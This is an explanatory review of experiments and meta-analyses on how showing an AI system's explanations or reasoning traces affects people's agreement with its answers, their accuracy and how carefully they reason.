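# Does showing an AI system's explanation change human answers? Effects on agreement and on careful reasoning

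## What an explanation could change, and how it is measured

AI systems that answer questions or recommend decisions often give reasons with the answer, such as a few supporting sentences, a step-by-step derivation, or a photograph with certain regions highlighted. Researchers in human-computer interaction and psychology run experiments to test how those reasons affect the people who see them. In the basic design, participants work through a series of cases with an AI system's help. One group sees only the system's answers (the answer-only condition). Another group sees the same answers with an explanation, which here means any reasons or supporting detail accompanying an answer. The researchers then compare how often each group's final answers match the system's, how often they are correct, and, in some studies, how carefully the participants thought.

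In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. Suppose an AI system answers "No". Someone who does not know the history has little besides their general opinion of the system to judge the answer by. Now suppose the system answers, "No. Paris hosted the Games in 1924 and 2024, and Tokyo hosted them in 1964 and 2021, so the two cities are level." The answer is still wrong, because Paris also hosted the Games in 1900, but a reader who remembers that can now see the mistake. Another reader sees four plausible dates, assumes the answer is based on research, and accepts a claim they might have doubted if the system had only said "No".

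An explanation might give readers evidence about whether the system's answer is right. If it does, they should accept more of the system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. This is the usual argument for providing explanations.

Explanations might instead persuade people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that readers may rely on how fluent the text is or on superficial signs of expertise, or may trust a system simply because it explains itself.

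The reasons in an explanation might instead prompt people to think. The first prediction is then that people who see an explanation will check more, by searching their memory, working through the steps or looking for a counterexample. The effect on their answers is less certain. Checking should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers when they can find the fault. But a reader who checks badly may reject a right answer, and one who checks a false explanation and finds no fault may become more convinced than before. The three effects can also mix within a group, and even within one person, who might check the first few explanations carefully and accept the rest without checking.

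### Forms of explanation

Most of the older experiments used specialised classifiers, systems that sort inputs into categories. Their explanations often highlight the features of the input that counted most towards the answer, such as words in a film review labelled "positive" or part of a scan used for a diagnosis. Other explanations break an answer into parts. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier task in which people estimated the calories in a photographed meal and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients.

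Language models produce written reasons, usually without being asked. Kim and colleagues define such an explanation as the details that support the answer, without assuming that those details describe how the model reached it. A written reason can therefore be a good argument for an answer that the model reached in some other way. Designers of feature highlights, by contrast, generally intend them to show something about how the classifier works.

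A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model produces before its final answer, mainly to improve that answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, point out that traces contain self-checks and signs of uncertainty, and that nobody designs them to persuade. In principle, these features could make traces more useful to a sceptical reader than a polished justification.

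Users of commercial products, however, rarely see the trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the readable text is always a summary written by a different model, and on recent models the developer interface omits even the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers who run the company's open-weight models not to show raw traces to end users, because the traces may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. It recommends showing a summary from a second model instead, as ChatGPT does. An experiment that shows full traces therefore tests something different from what most users see. If an experiment shows summaries, its results depend on both the model that produced the trace and the model that summarized it.

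Even the raw trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to predict the final answer from partway through the trace. They also had a second language model try to predict it from the text alone. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could identify the final answer well before it could be predicted from the text. The gap was smaller on graduate-level science questions, and for DeepSeek-R1, one of the two large models they studied, the two kinds of prediction improved at almost the same rate. So the trace matched the model's actual reasoning more closely on hard problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, across several families of reasoning models, the answer often becomes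 fixed in a single step well before the trace ends, and later steps leave its probability unchanged.

The wording of a step is a poor guide to whether it affects the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from successive points in its trace and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both raise the possibility of an error in the working. The first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. A person reading the trace would probably take both as signs of diligence. A reader can still check the argument on its merits, as with the dates of the Paris Games, but this result weakens the case for thinking an answer is probably right because the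 system seems to have checked its work.

### Agreement, accuracy and the difference between them

The simplest outcome to record is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Many papers call this reliance. It counts both accepting a right answer and accepting a wrong one, which a designer would want to separate because the second is a mistake. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance.

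For a task with two possible answers, such as yes or no, the relation between these quantities is exact. Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *R* the rate at which people accept its right answers, and *W* the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. Then:

agreement = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*

accuracy = *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*)

The rate of overreliance is *W*, and the rate of underreliance is 1 − *R*. Discrimination, meaning how much more often people accept right answers than wrong ones, is *R* − *W*. The formulas for agreement and accuracy differ only in the last term, because accepting a wrong answer raises agreement and lowers accuracy.

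Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and in the answer-only condition people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Agreement is 0.56 + 0.15, or 71%, and accuracy happens to be 71% as well. With explanations, *R* rises to 0.88 and *W* to 0.65. Agreement climbs ten points to 81.1%, but accuracy reaches only 72.1%, compared with 70% for accepting every answer. Discrimination drops from 30 points to 23, so people have become worse at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Their accuracy still rises slightly because the system is right more often than wrong, so accepting more of its answers overall helps a little.

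With the same changes in *R* and *W*, the result depends on how good the system is:

| Share of AI answers that are right | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with explanation | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0% | 76.5% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| 70% | 71.0% | 81.1% | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| 90% | 77.0% | 85.7% | 77.0% | 82.7% |

The break-even point lies at about 65%. Below it, these explanations make people's answers worse, although agreement rises most in exactly that range.

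Even with *p* fixed at 0.7, the same 10.1-point rise in agreement could raise or lower accuracy. If people agree more often only when the AI is right, *R* goes from 0.80 to about 0.94 and accuracy rises by 10.1 points. If they agree more often only when the AI is wrong, *W* goes from 0.50 to about 0.84 and accuracy falls by 10.1 points. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish between these cases. If a study also reports accuracy and *p*, readers can calculate *R* and *W*, at least in a two-answer task.

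Chen and colleagues provide a real case in which extra agreement had different consequences. Their participants played hiring managers who screened job candidates with an AI's advice. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the same two ratings as the AI, which was more accurate than people working unaided. Showing an extensive version of the AI's reasoning raised agreement from 88.7% to 90.7%, and accuracy rose modestly. In the next 20 rounds, participants also saw a third rating, for personality fit, which they knew the AI lacked, so they could now outperform it. Agreement fell in every group, as it should have, but remained higher among those who saw the reasoning (81.7%) than among those who did not (77.3%). Having the third rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without displayed reasoning and by 15.0 with it. Chen and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as a sign that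 the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. Part of the difference arises because the gain is measured from first-phase accuracy, which the reasoning had already raised.

When a task has more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong answer without knowing the correct one. Another of Kim and colleagues' questions asks how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if someone starts with one grain and doubles the number on each square. An AI might answer 2⁶³, which is right for a chessboard. A person could notice the error but not know how many squares a Go board has. For such tasks, the accuracy formula replaces 1 − *W* with the rate of error recovery, which means rejecting the wrong answer and also giving the correct one. Overreliance can therefore fall without any improvement in accuracy if people reject the AI's wrong answers but don't find the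 correct ones.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they feel 80% sure of are correct. An explanation can worsen calibration without changing any answers, by making people surer of the answers they would have given anyway. Calibration can also be measured for an AI system that hedges, which means it indicates, in words or with a number, that its answer may be wrong.

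Agreement is also a flawed measure of influence, because people may already hold the answer the AI gives. Someone who already believed that Paris had hosted the Games more often would agree with the AI's "Yes" without relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a paper on reliance on language models, makes this objection to treating agreement as reliance. The usual remedy is to ask people for their own answer first, then let them revise it after seeing the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this procedure.

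When researchers record a person's first answer before showing the system's, they can look only at cases where the two disagree. They can measure how often a person who was wrong switches to the system's right answer, and how often a person who was right keeps their answer when the system is wrong. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report these two rates. The rates isolate influence better than agreement does, but they exclude cases where the person and the system start with the same wrong answer. In those cases, a visibly faulty explanation might do the most good by leading the person to think again. The procedure also makes people commit to an answer before they see any advice, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

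### Weighing reasons and merely noticing them

Much of the literature uses dual-process theory to account for why the same explanation might inform one reader and simply persuade another. The theory holds that human reasoning draws on two kinds of mental process. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which fast, autonomous processes supply a default response, which slower, reflective thinking may then change. Reflective thinking makes heavy demands on working memory and lets a person consider hypothetical possibilities, such as that the answer on the screen is false. It corresponds to deliberation, which means effortful checking or reasoning rather than accepting the first plausible answer.

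Evans and Stanovich warn against reading too much into the labels. Intuition is typically fast, but a quick response may still involve reflection. Intuition is also often right, and reflection can be wrong. Some critics of the theory argue that a single kind of rule-based process accounts for both intuitive and deliberate judgements. For experiments on AI explanations, the warnings matter more than this dispute, because they mean that time spent on an explanation and a correct final answer are both weak evidence of deliberation.

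Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose, though not necessarily consciously, whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Some explanations do little to reduce that effort. If the task is to answer a question about a passage, comparing the AI's written reasons with the passage may take as long as answering the question alone, and a person looking to save effort will accept the AI's answer without doing either. They predict that explanations reduce overreliance most when the task is hard to do alone and the explanation is easy to check.

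Research on persuasion drew a similar distinction decades earlier. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) separates a central route, in which people change their minds because they have weighed the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to a cue such as the speaker's credentials. In the experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recording in favour of compulsory final-year exams. Some heard strong arguments, with statistics and other data, while others heard weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took a similar exam and went on to a prestigious post. Some learned that the recording came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a high-school class. Half believed that the exams might begin the following year, and half that they were ten years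 away.

Students who expected to take the exams themselves responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. The source mattered more to students with nothing at stake, and only they agreed significantly more with the expert source than with the high-school class.

In that study, both versions of the recording contained eight arguments and were the same length. Petty and colleagues kept the number constant because an earlier experiment had varied it, and listeners can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them. Later work supported this concern. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite a 1984 study in which people who were apparently following simple rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. People may likewise agree more with an AI simply because it gives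 an explanation. In the hiring experiment, Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a brief version of the reasoning, with one line of argument instead of the three in the extensive version. Agreement was practically the same for both, as one would expect if people responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its amount.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, dispute that there are two routes. They treat cues and arguments alike as evidence from which people draw conclusions by the same process. On that view, someone who trusts an AI because it gives reasons is still reasoning, from the premise that systems that give reasons tend to be right. That premise is reasonable if the system is usually right, but it doesn't help the person identify wrong answers that also come with reasons. The distinction between trusting an answer because it comes with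 reasons and evaluating those reasons therefore still matters in practice, even if both involve the same process.

Experimenters cannot tell from the agreement rate which of these things happened. Two people who accept the same right answer count equally, even if one went through the list of host cities and the other only saw that there was a list. Splitting acceptance into *R* and *W* helps a good deal, but it does not identify the process either. Discrimination could improve without any deliberation if the system's wrong answers came with clumsier text, because readers who judge by fluency would then reject the wrong answers. A careful reader can also accept a false answer after weighing a well-made argument for it. To tell these cases apart, experimenters have to vary the quality of the reasons while holding the answer fixed, as Petty and colleagues did with their recordings, or find a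 way to observe the checking itself.

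## Experiments comparing an answer alone with an answer and its explanation

The simplest way to measure an explanation's effect is to show it to some people and hide it from others, while keeping the system's answers the same. Researchers ran such experiments before chatbots became common, and the results of two from 2020 seem at first to conflict.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to look at 24 photographs of meals and judge whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each meal and was right three-quarters of the time. People who had no help got 46% right, those who saw only the AI's answers got 68%, and those who also saw explanations got 74%. Only 19 people were in the answer-only group, compared with 65 in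 the explanation group, but the researchers repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Half of the explanations showed photographs of four plates that the AI classed as similar, and half listed the ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake. In one case, a careful look at the four photographs would show that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredient lists, although most of them preferred the lists and trusted them more. Buçinca and colleagues compared right and wrong recommendations only for these two kinds of explanation, so it is unclear whether the six-point gain over the answer-only condition came from participants accepting more right answers or catching more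 wrong ones.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) raised a more general objection to results of this kind. They looked at recent experiments in which explanations had improved people's accuracy, and in all of them the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87%. When a system is that much better than its users, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content. Participants who saw explanations in the meal experiment also did worse than the AI alone, scoring 74% when they could have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

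Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, where the AI was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, where it was right 65% of the time. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave short written arguments for the logic questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an explanation to these. Explanations did not detectably improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% with them.

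For the beer reviews and the logic questions, the average stayed flat because two opposite changes offset each other. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to get right unaided, and participants learned after every review whether they had been correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest this may have made them wary of the AI. This is a guess made after the fact, but the participants' own accounts fit it. Of those reading book reviews, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering logic questions.

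Of the participants who mentioned the highlighted words, around three in ten said the highlights had helped them get through the reviews faster, a use the researchers had not been testing. Fewer said they had used the highlights to check the AI's reasoning.

### Chatbot answers with and without reasons

Chatbots give reasons by default, so researchers who want an answer-only condition have to remove them. Before doing that, Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT much as they normally would, in June 2024. Each person worked through three questions while thinking aloud, for a total of 48 attempts. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 attempts where its first reply was right, and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were no less confident when they agreed with a wrong answer, averaging about 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 6.0 when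 they agreed with a right one.

The researchers then asked everyone to try the same questions again and give ChatGPT follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or say why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeat attempts, people gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. Participants who became more confident mentioned seeing sources, getting the same answer several times and having more information.

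Participants who got a question right despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT had usually checked sources or noticed a fault in the explanation. This happened 11 times over both rounds, and in seven of those cases the participant had looked at sources. One person first accepted a wrong answer to the question about rice on a Go board, then saw from the sources that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size. Another noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car and kept asking until the dates made sense. Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least fairly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, which users cannot check.

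The think-aloud study had few participants and no answer-only condition, so it could only suggest what to test. For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 people and preregistered the study, publishing their design and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, helped by "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. They had actually prepared every reply in advance, and got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Each participant saw one reply for every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Theta was therefore right half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this or whether their own answers were correct.

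The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. One was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The correct answer without an explanation was just "no". The version with an explanation added that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
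|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it because right and wrong answers were equally common. Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement by 11.0 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The analysis found no significant evidence that the effect depended on whether Theta was right, and Kim and colleagues interpret the result as a general increase in reliance.

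In the first row of the table, people who saw only the answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. Adding explanations raised discrimination from −11.0 points to −4.6. When sources were present, adding explanations lowered discrimination from 5.2 points to 3.0. Together, these figures don't show that explanations made people better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but overall agreement rose by almost eight points in both cases.

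Explanations also raised participants' confidence. Without sources, the average rose from 4.55 to 5.26 on the seven-point scale when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. When participants rated how well each reply justified its answer, explanations of right and wrong answers scored almost the same (5.52 and 5.51). With explanations, the share who wrote a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. Asking another question is one of the main ways a chatbot user could discover a mistake, so outside the laboratory this drop might matter more than a few points of agreement.

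People spent only slightly longer on a question when the answer came with an explanation, on average about two seconds more when Theta was right and ten when it was wrong. Neither difference was significant. The explanation about Brazil is about 80 words long and would take perhaps 20 seconds to read properly, so many participants must have skimmed the explanations or spent less time thinking for themselves. They were also slightly less likely to open a source when they had an explanation (25.0% against 28.2% when Theta was right, 22.1% against 27.9% when it was wrong), but this difference was not significant either. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

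Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement by six points when Theta was right and lowered it by ten when Theta was wrong, which is what explanations are supposed to do. People also took longer over questions with sources, especially when Theta was wrong. On the questions Theta got wrong, participants who opened a source answered 37% correctly, compared with 24% for those who had sources and ignored them. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful in general. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that chatbots provide.

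Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the wrong reply about Brazil, for example, Theta answered yes but then gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is just under half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

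The design could make explanations look more persuasive than they are, because every participant saw some answers with explanations and some without. Someone who has just read a full paragraph of reasons may well find the next one-line answer suspicious, which would widen the gap between the conditions by lowering agreement with bare answers. Indeed, 28 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no explanation. Experiments that assign each person to only one condition avoid this problem.

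### Reasons that add no new facts

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) divided 320 people into separate groups and showed them short tables describing real individuals. Half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course. The other half used US census records to predict whether each person earned more than $108,000 a year in today's money. OpenAI's GPT-4o had made its own prediction for every case, and was right about two-thirds of the time on the students and nearly three-quarters of the time on the incomes.

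One group saw only the predictions. Three other groups also saw reasons, which GPT-4o had written in a neutral style, a persuasive style or, to use the prompt's wording, "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". For a 28-year-old executive, the neutral version listed her occupation, degree and capital gains. The most extreme version described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

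These explanations added almost nothing to the table except generalities, such as that managers tend to be well paid. They did little to help participants catch mistakes, unlike the population figures for Brazil, which people could at least check. If explanations affected people only by supplying evidence, these should have made almost no difference.

People followed GPT-4o most often when its predictions came with neutral reasons, and only this group differed significantly from the group that saw predictions alone (p = .03). Marusich and colleagues had predicted that agreement would rise as the reasons became more persuasive. Instead, it was lower with the propaganda than with neutral reasons, perhaps because participants found the propaganda unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44), and people's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well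 in all of them. With 80 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a change of two or three points in accuracy.

GPT-4o was right more often than not, so extra agreement would normally have made people more accurate, but it didn't. When the researchers looked separately at right and wrong predictions, they found that the extra agreement came largely from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. This analysis was exploratory and not part of their registered plan. Such analyses turn up chance patterns more easily than planned ones, so the result deserves less weight than the overall rise in agreement. It resembles what Bansal and colleagues found with the beer reviews and the logic questions. In both cases, the gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones roughly cancelled out.

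Another exploratory analysis found that people responded most slowly after reading the propaganda. They may have been thinking carefully, but they could equally have been rereading a strange text. The response times also cannot show whether people thought longer with an explanation than without one, because timing began at different points. It began as soon as the prediction appeared for people who saw only a prediction, but for those who saw an explanation it began only after the whole text had appeared, one word at a time. They could study the table while they waited.

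After six practice rounds, the participants did 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. Kim and colleagues gave no feedback. Agreement rose in both experiments, which suggests that explanations can sway people even when they have some way to judge how good the system is.

### Reasoning shown after people have answered

In both of these experiments, participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Some may have accepted the explanation to avoid the work of forming an opinion. Chen and colleagues prevented this in their hiring experiment by having the 752 participants first decide on each candidate alone, using ten past hiring decisions as a guide. Participants then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, both before and after seeing the recommendation, which gave them a reason to take the first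 decision seriously.

Because people answered first, they couldn't use the AI's reasoning as a substitute for looking at the candidate, and its recommendation couldn't anchor their initial view. Agreement still rose. In the first 20 rounds, when people and the AI had the same information, it rose by 2.0 percentage points with the extensive reasoning and 1.3 with the brief version. Only the increase with the extensive reasoning was clearly significant (p = .005, against p = .053 for the brief version).

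The effect was larger in the later 20 rounds, at about four points with either the brief or the extensive reasoning, even though participants now had the personality rating that the AI lacked. That rating mattered more to the correct decision than either of the other two ratings. People who saw the brief reasoning gained less accuracy from the personality rating than people who saw no reasoning (16.2 points against 18.2), as did people who saw the extensive reasoning.

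Chen and colleagues also tried to rule out other causes of any differences between the groups. People who saw no reasoning saw a message that the AI was thinking, which stayed up for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. Everyone therefore believed that the AI reasoned, and the groups with no reasoning and brief reasoning waited equally long.

Participants who answered first may still have accepted the AI's reasons to avoid redoing the work. Some may also have learned from the explanations. An explanation that compares a candidate with past cases shows how to use those cases, and a participant could apply that method in later rounds before seeing the AI's recommendation. Chen and colleagues report how often final decisions matched the AI's, a measure that does not separate these effects from outright changes of mind.

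The researchers had a model rewrite the original reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before showing it to participants. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, told as though the writer were working it out in the moment. For the brief version, they asked for a single line of reasoning that reached a clear decision. The rewriting probably removed any doubts in the original trace, so participants read something closer to a tidy justification than to a raw trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) instead used raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1, on science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The study had only 25 people per group. Participants judged 64.5% of answers correct when they saw the trace, 66.0% when they saw an argument for the answer,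 and 57.3% when they saw the answer alone.

### An apparent exception

The title of Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), *The Drawback of Insight: Detailed Explanations Can Reduce Agreement with XAI* (explainable AI), seems to contradict all this. They showed 225 people heavily blurred photographs of everyday objects, which a simulated AI labelled correctly 80% of the time. One group saw only the label, such as "trophy". A second got an empty explanation, that the object was a trophy because it looked like one. A third got a meaningful explanation, which mentioned the gold-coloured cup and the square white base. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the label on a seven-point scale.

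Pias and colleagues report no overall drop in agreement. Agreement was lower with the explained labels than with the bare ones only among participants who said they were not comfortable with everyday technology and those who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. Among people low in neuroticism, the type of explanation made no difference.

The detail in the explanations also does not seem to be what put people off. The empty explanations had nearly the same effect in these groups as the meaningful ones, so any added text may have been enough. The evidence is also weak, because the researchers measured comfort with technology by a single question and neuroticism by part of a ten-item personality test, and they analysed how strongly people agreed with labels without separating right labels from wrong ones. The experiment gives reason to doubt that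 explanations sway everyone in the same direction, but it does not show that they lower agreement in general.

The task may also have made participants harder to persuade, because they were looking at the same blurred picture as the AI and could decide for themselves whether they saw a gold cup. In the experiment with Theta, most people could not judge the claims independently.

### How large the effect is, and for whom

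Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, carried out one of the most recent direct tests, and its results are fairly typical. In this preregistered experiment, 240 people who had experience of buying or assessing used cars judged whether the asking prices in online adverts were reasonable. GPT-5.1 supplied the advice, and the researchers selected adverts so that it was right exactly 75% of the time. Some groups saw explanations and others did not. (Half of each also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details.)

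Explanations raised agreement with right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Agreement with wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three points, to 65%. Mishra and colleagues warn against taking these results as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

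The participants would have reached 75% accuracy by accepting all of the AI's advice. When they rejected its advice, that advice was more than twice as likely to be right as wrong. Relying too little on the AI was the bigger problem in this task, so pushing participants towards agreement helped, whether or not they had weighed the reasons.

In the experiments with written reasons, showing an explanation typically raised agreement with the AI by one to nine percentage points. The smallest increases came in the first half of the hiring experiment, where people already agreed with the AI almost nine times in ten and had little room to agree more. One of the larger increases, nearly eight points, came with Theta, where the questions were hard and an answer alone gave people no basis for judging it. In the second half of the hiring experiment, an increase of about four points means that the average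 participant agreed with the AI on roughly one more candidate out of 20. This effect on each person is modest, but it could add up across millions of users.

The effects on accuracy are smaller and less consistent. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, accuracy fell by about one point when explanations were added to sources and rose by about three when they were added to bare answers, much as it did with the used cars. The small experiment by Palod and colleagues produced larger gains, of 4.5 points with an argument for the answer and 6.6 with the raw trace. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, find little average benefit from explanations over the AI's answer alone. Effects of a few points are hard to measure. Mishra and colleagues calculated that their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point difference in accuracy, which is larger than the difference they found. A result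 like that of Marusich and colleagues is therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

Almost all participants in these experiments were paid online volunteers, most of whom worked through a batch of unfamiliar cases in 15 or 20 minutes. Several of the researchers paid a flat fee, so participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right. Low stakes cannot fully explain the results, because agreement also rose when Chen and colleagues paid for correct decisions, but a few cents is a weak incentive compared with what is at stake in one's own medical or financial decisions. The interfaces also pushed people to attend to the explanations, which a chatbot user can scroll past. Chen and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues made the text appear word by word, and Mishra and colleagues kept each advert on the screen for at least 20 seconds.

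The AI systems were also wrong far more often than a current chatbot is on ordinary factual questions. Researchers need frequent errors to study overreliance. If Theta had been right 98% of the time, about 85% of participants would have seen no mistakes in their eight questions, leaving almost no data on overreliance. But the high error rate makes it hard to apply the effect on accuracy to everyday use. If a system were right 90% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as they accepted Theta's, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 63% to 72%, compared with a gain of three points when Theta was right half the time.

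The rates would probably change, however. People who find that a system is nearly always right are likely to accept more of its answers, with or without explanations, which would leave explanations less room to raise agreement. They would also have less reason to examine an explanation closely in the rare cases when the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues say later experiments should test whether explanations work differently with more accurate systems.

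## Meta-analyses of explanation experiments

A single experiment can rarely detect a change of two or three points in accuracy, so researchers combine the results of many. A standardised effect size puts results from different tasks on one scale by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread). A random-effects meta-analysis averages these effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and assumes the true effect varies from study to study.

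*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pools the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with others from nine articles. According to its figures, participants in the meal experiment scored six points higher with explanations than with the AI's answers alone. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the effect size is about 0.5, usually called medium. Because the answer-only group was small, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) is wide, from just below zero to about 1.

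People who saw an AI's answers with explanations did better than people who had no help, by 0.59 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.79). They did only 0.07 better than people who saw the answers alone, and the interval of −0.15 to 0.30 includes both a modest benefit and a small harm. This second comparison included 999 participants. Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could help or hurt a good deal in a particular task even if they make little difference on average.

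### A larger set of studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled the number of articles to 27. Haag selected them from about 1,000 records, found by searching three academic databases and following citations in both directions. They describe 33 studies in which participants chose between set options that were objectively right or wrong. Each study had to assign a separate group to each condition and show explanations during the task. The explanations had to be highlighted features, similar examples or counterfactuals, which describe how a case would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Haag left out studies in which people had to guess what the AI would say, and eight articles for which no standard deviation was available.

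People who saw AI answers with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher (0.28 to 0.76) than people working unaided, in a comparison with about 4,600 participants. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher (0.01 to 0.16) than people who saw AI answers without explanations, in a comparison with about 7,700. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, scores had standard deviations of roughly 5 to 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one percentage point of accuracy or less. Most of the benefit over working unaided therefore seems to come from the AI's answers.

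An earlier workshop version of the same work, Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 16 studies and also found an effect of 0.09 over AI alone, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.18. The full version added studies, which narrowed the interval enough to make the result statistically significant but did not change the estimate.

The answer depends slightly on what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence percentage as one, while Haag put answers with a confidence percentage in the AI-alone group, along with bare answers. The comparison group in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues saw such percentages, so it received explanations under Schemmer and colleagues' definition but not under Haag's.

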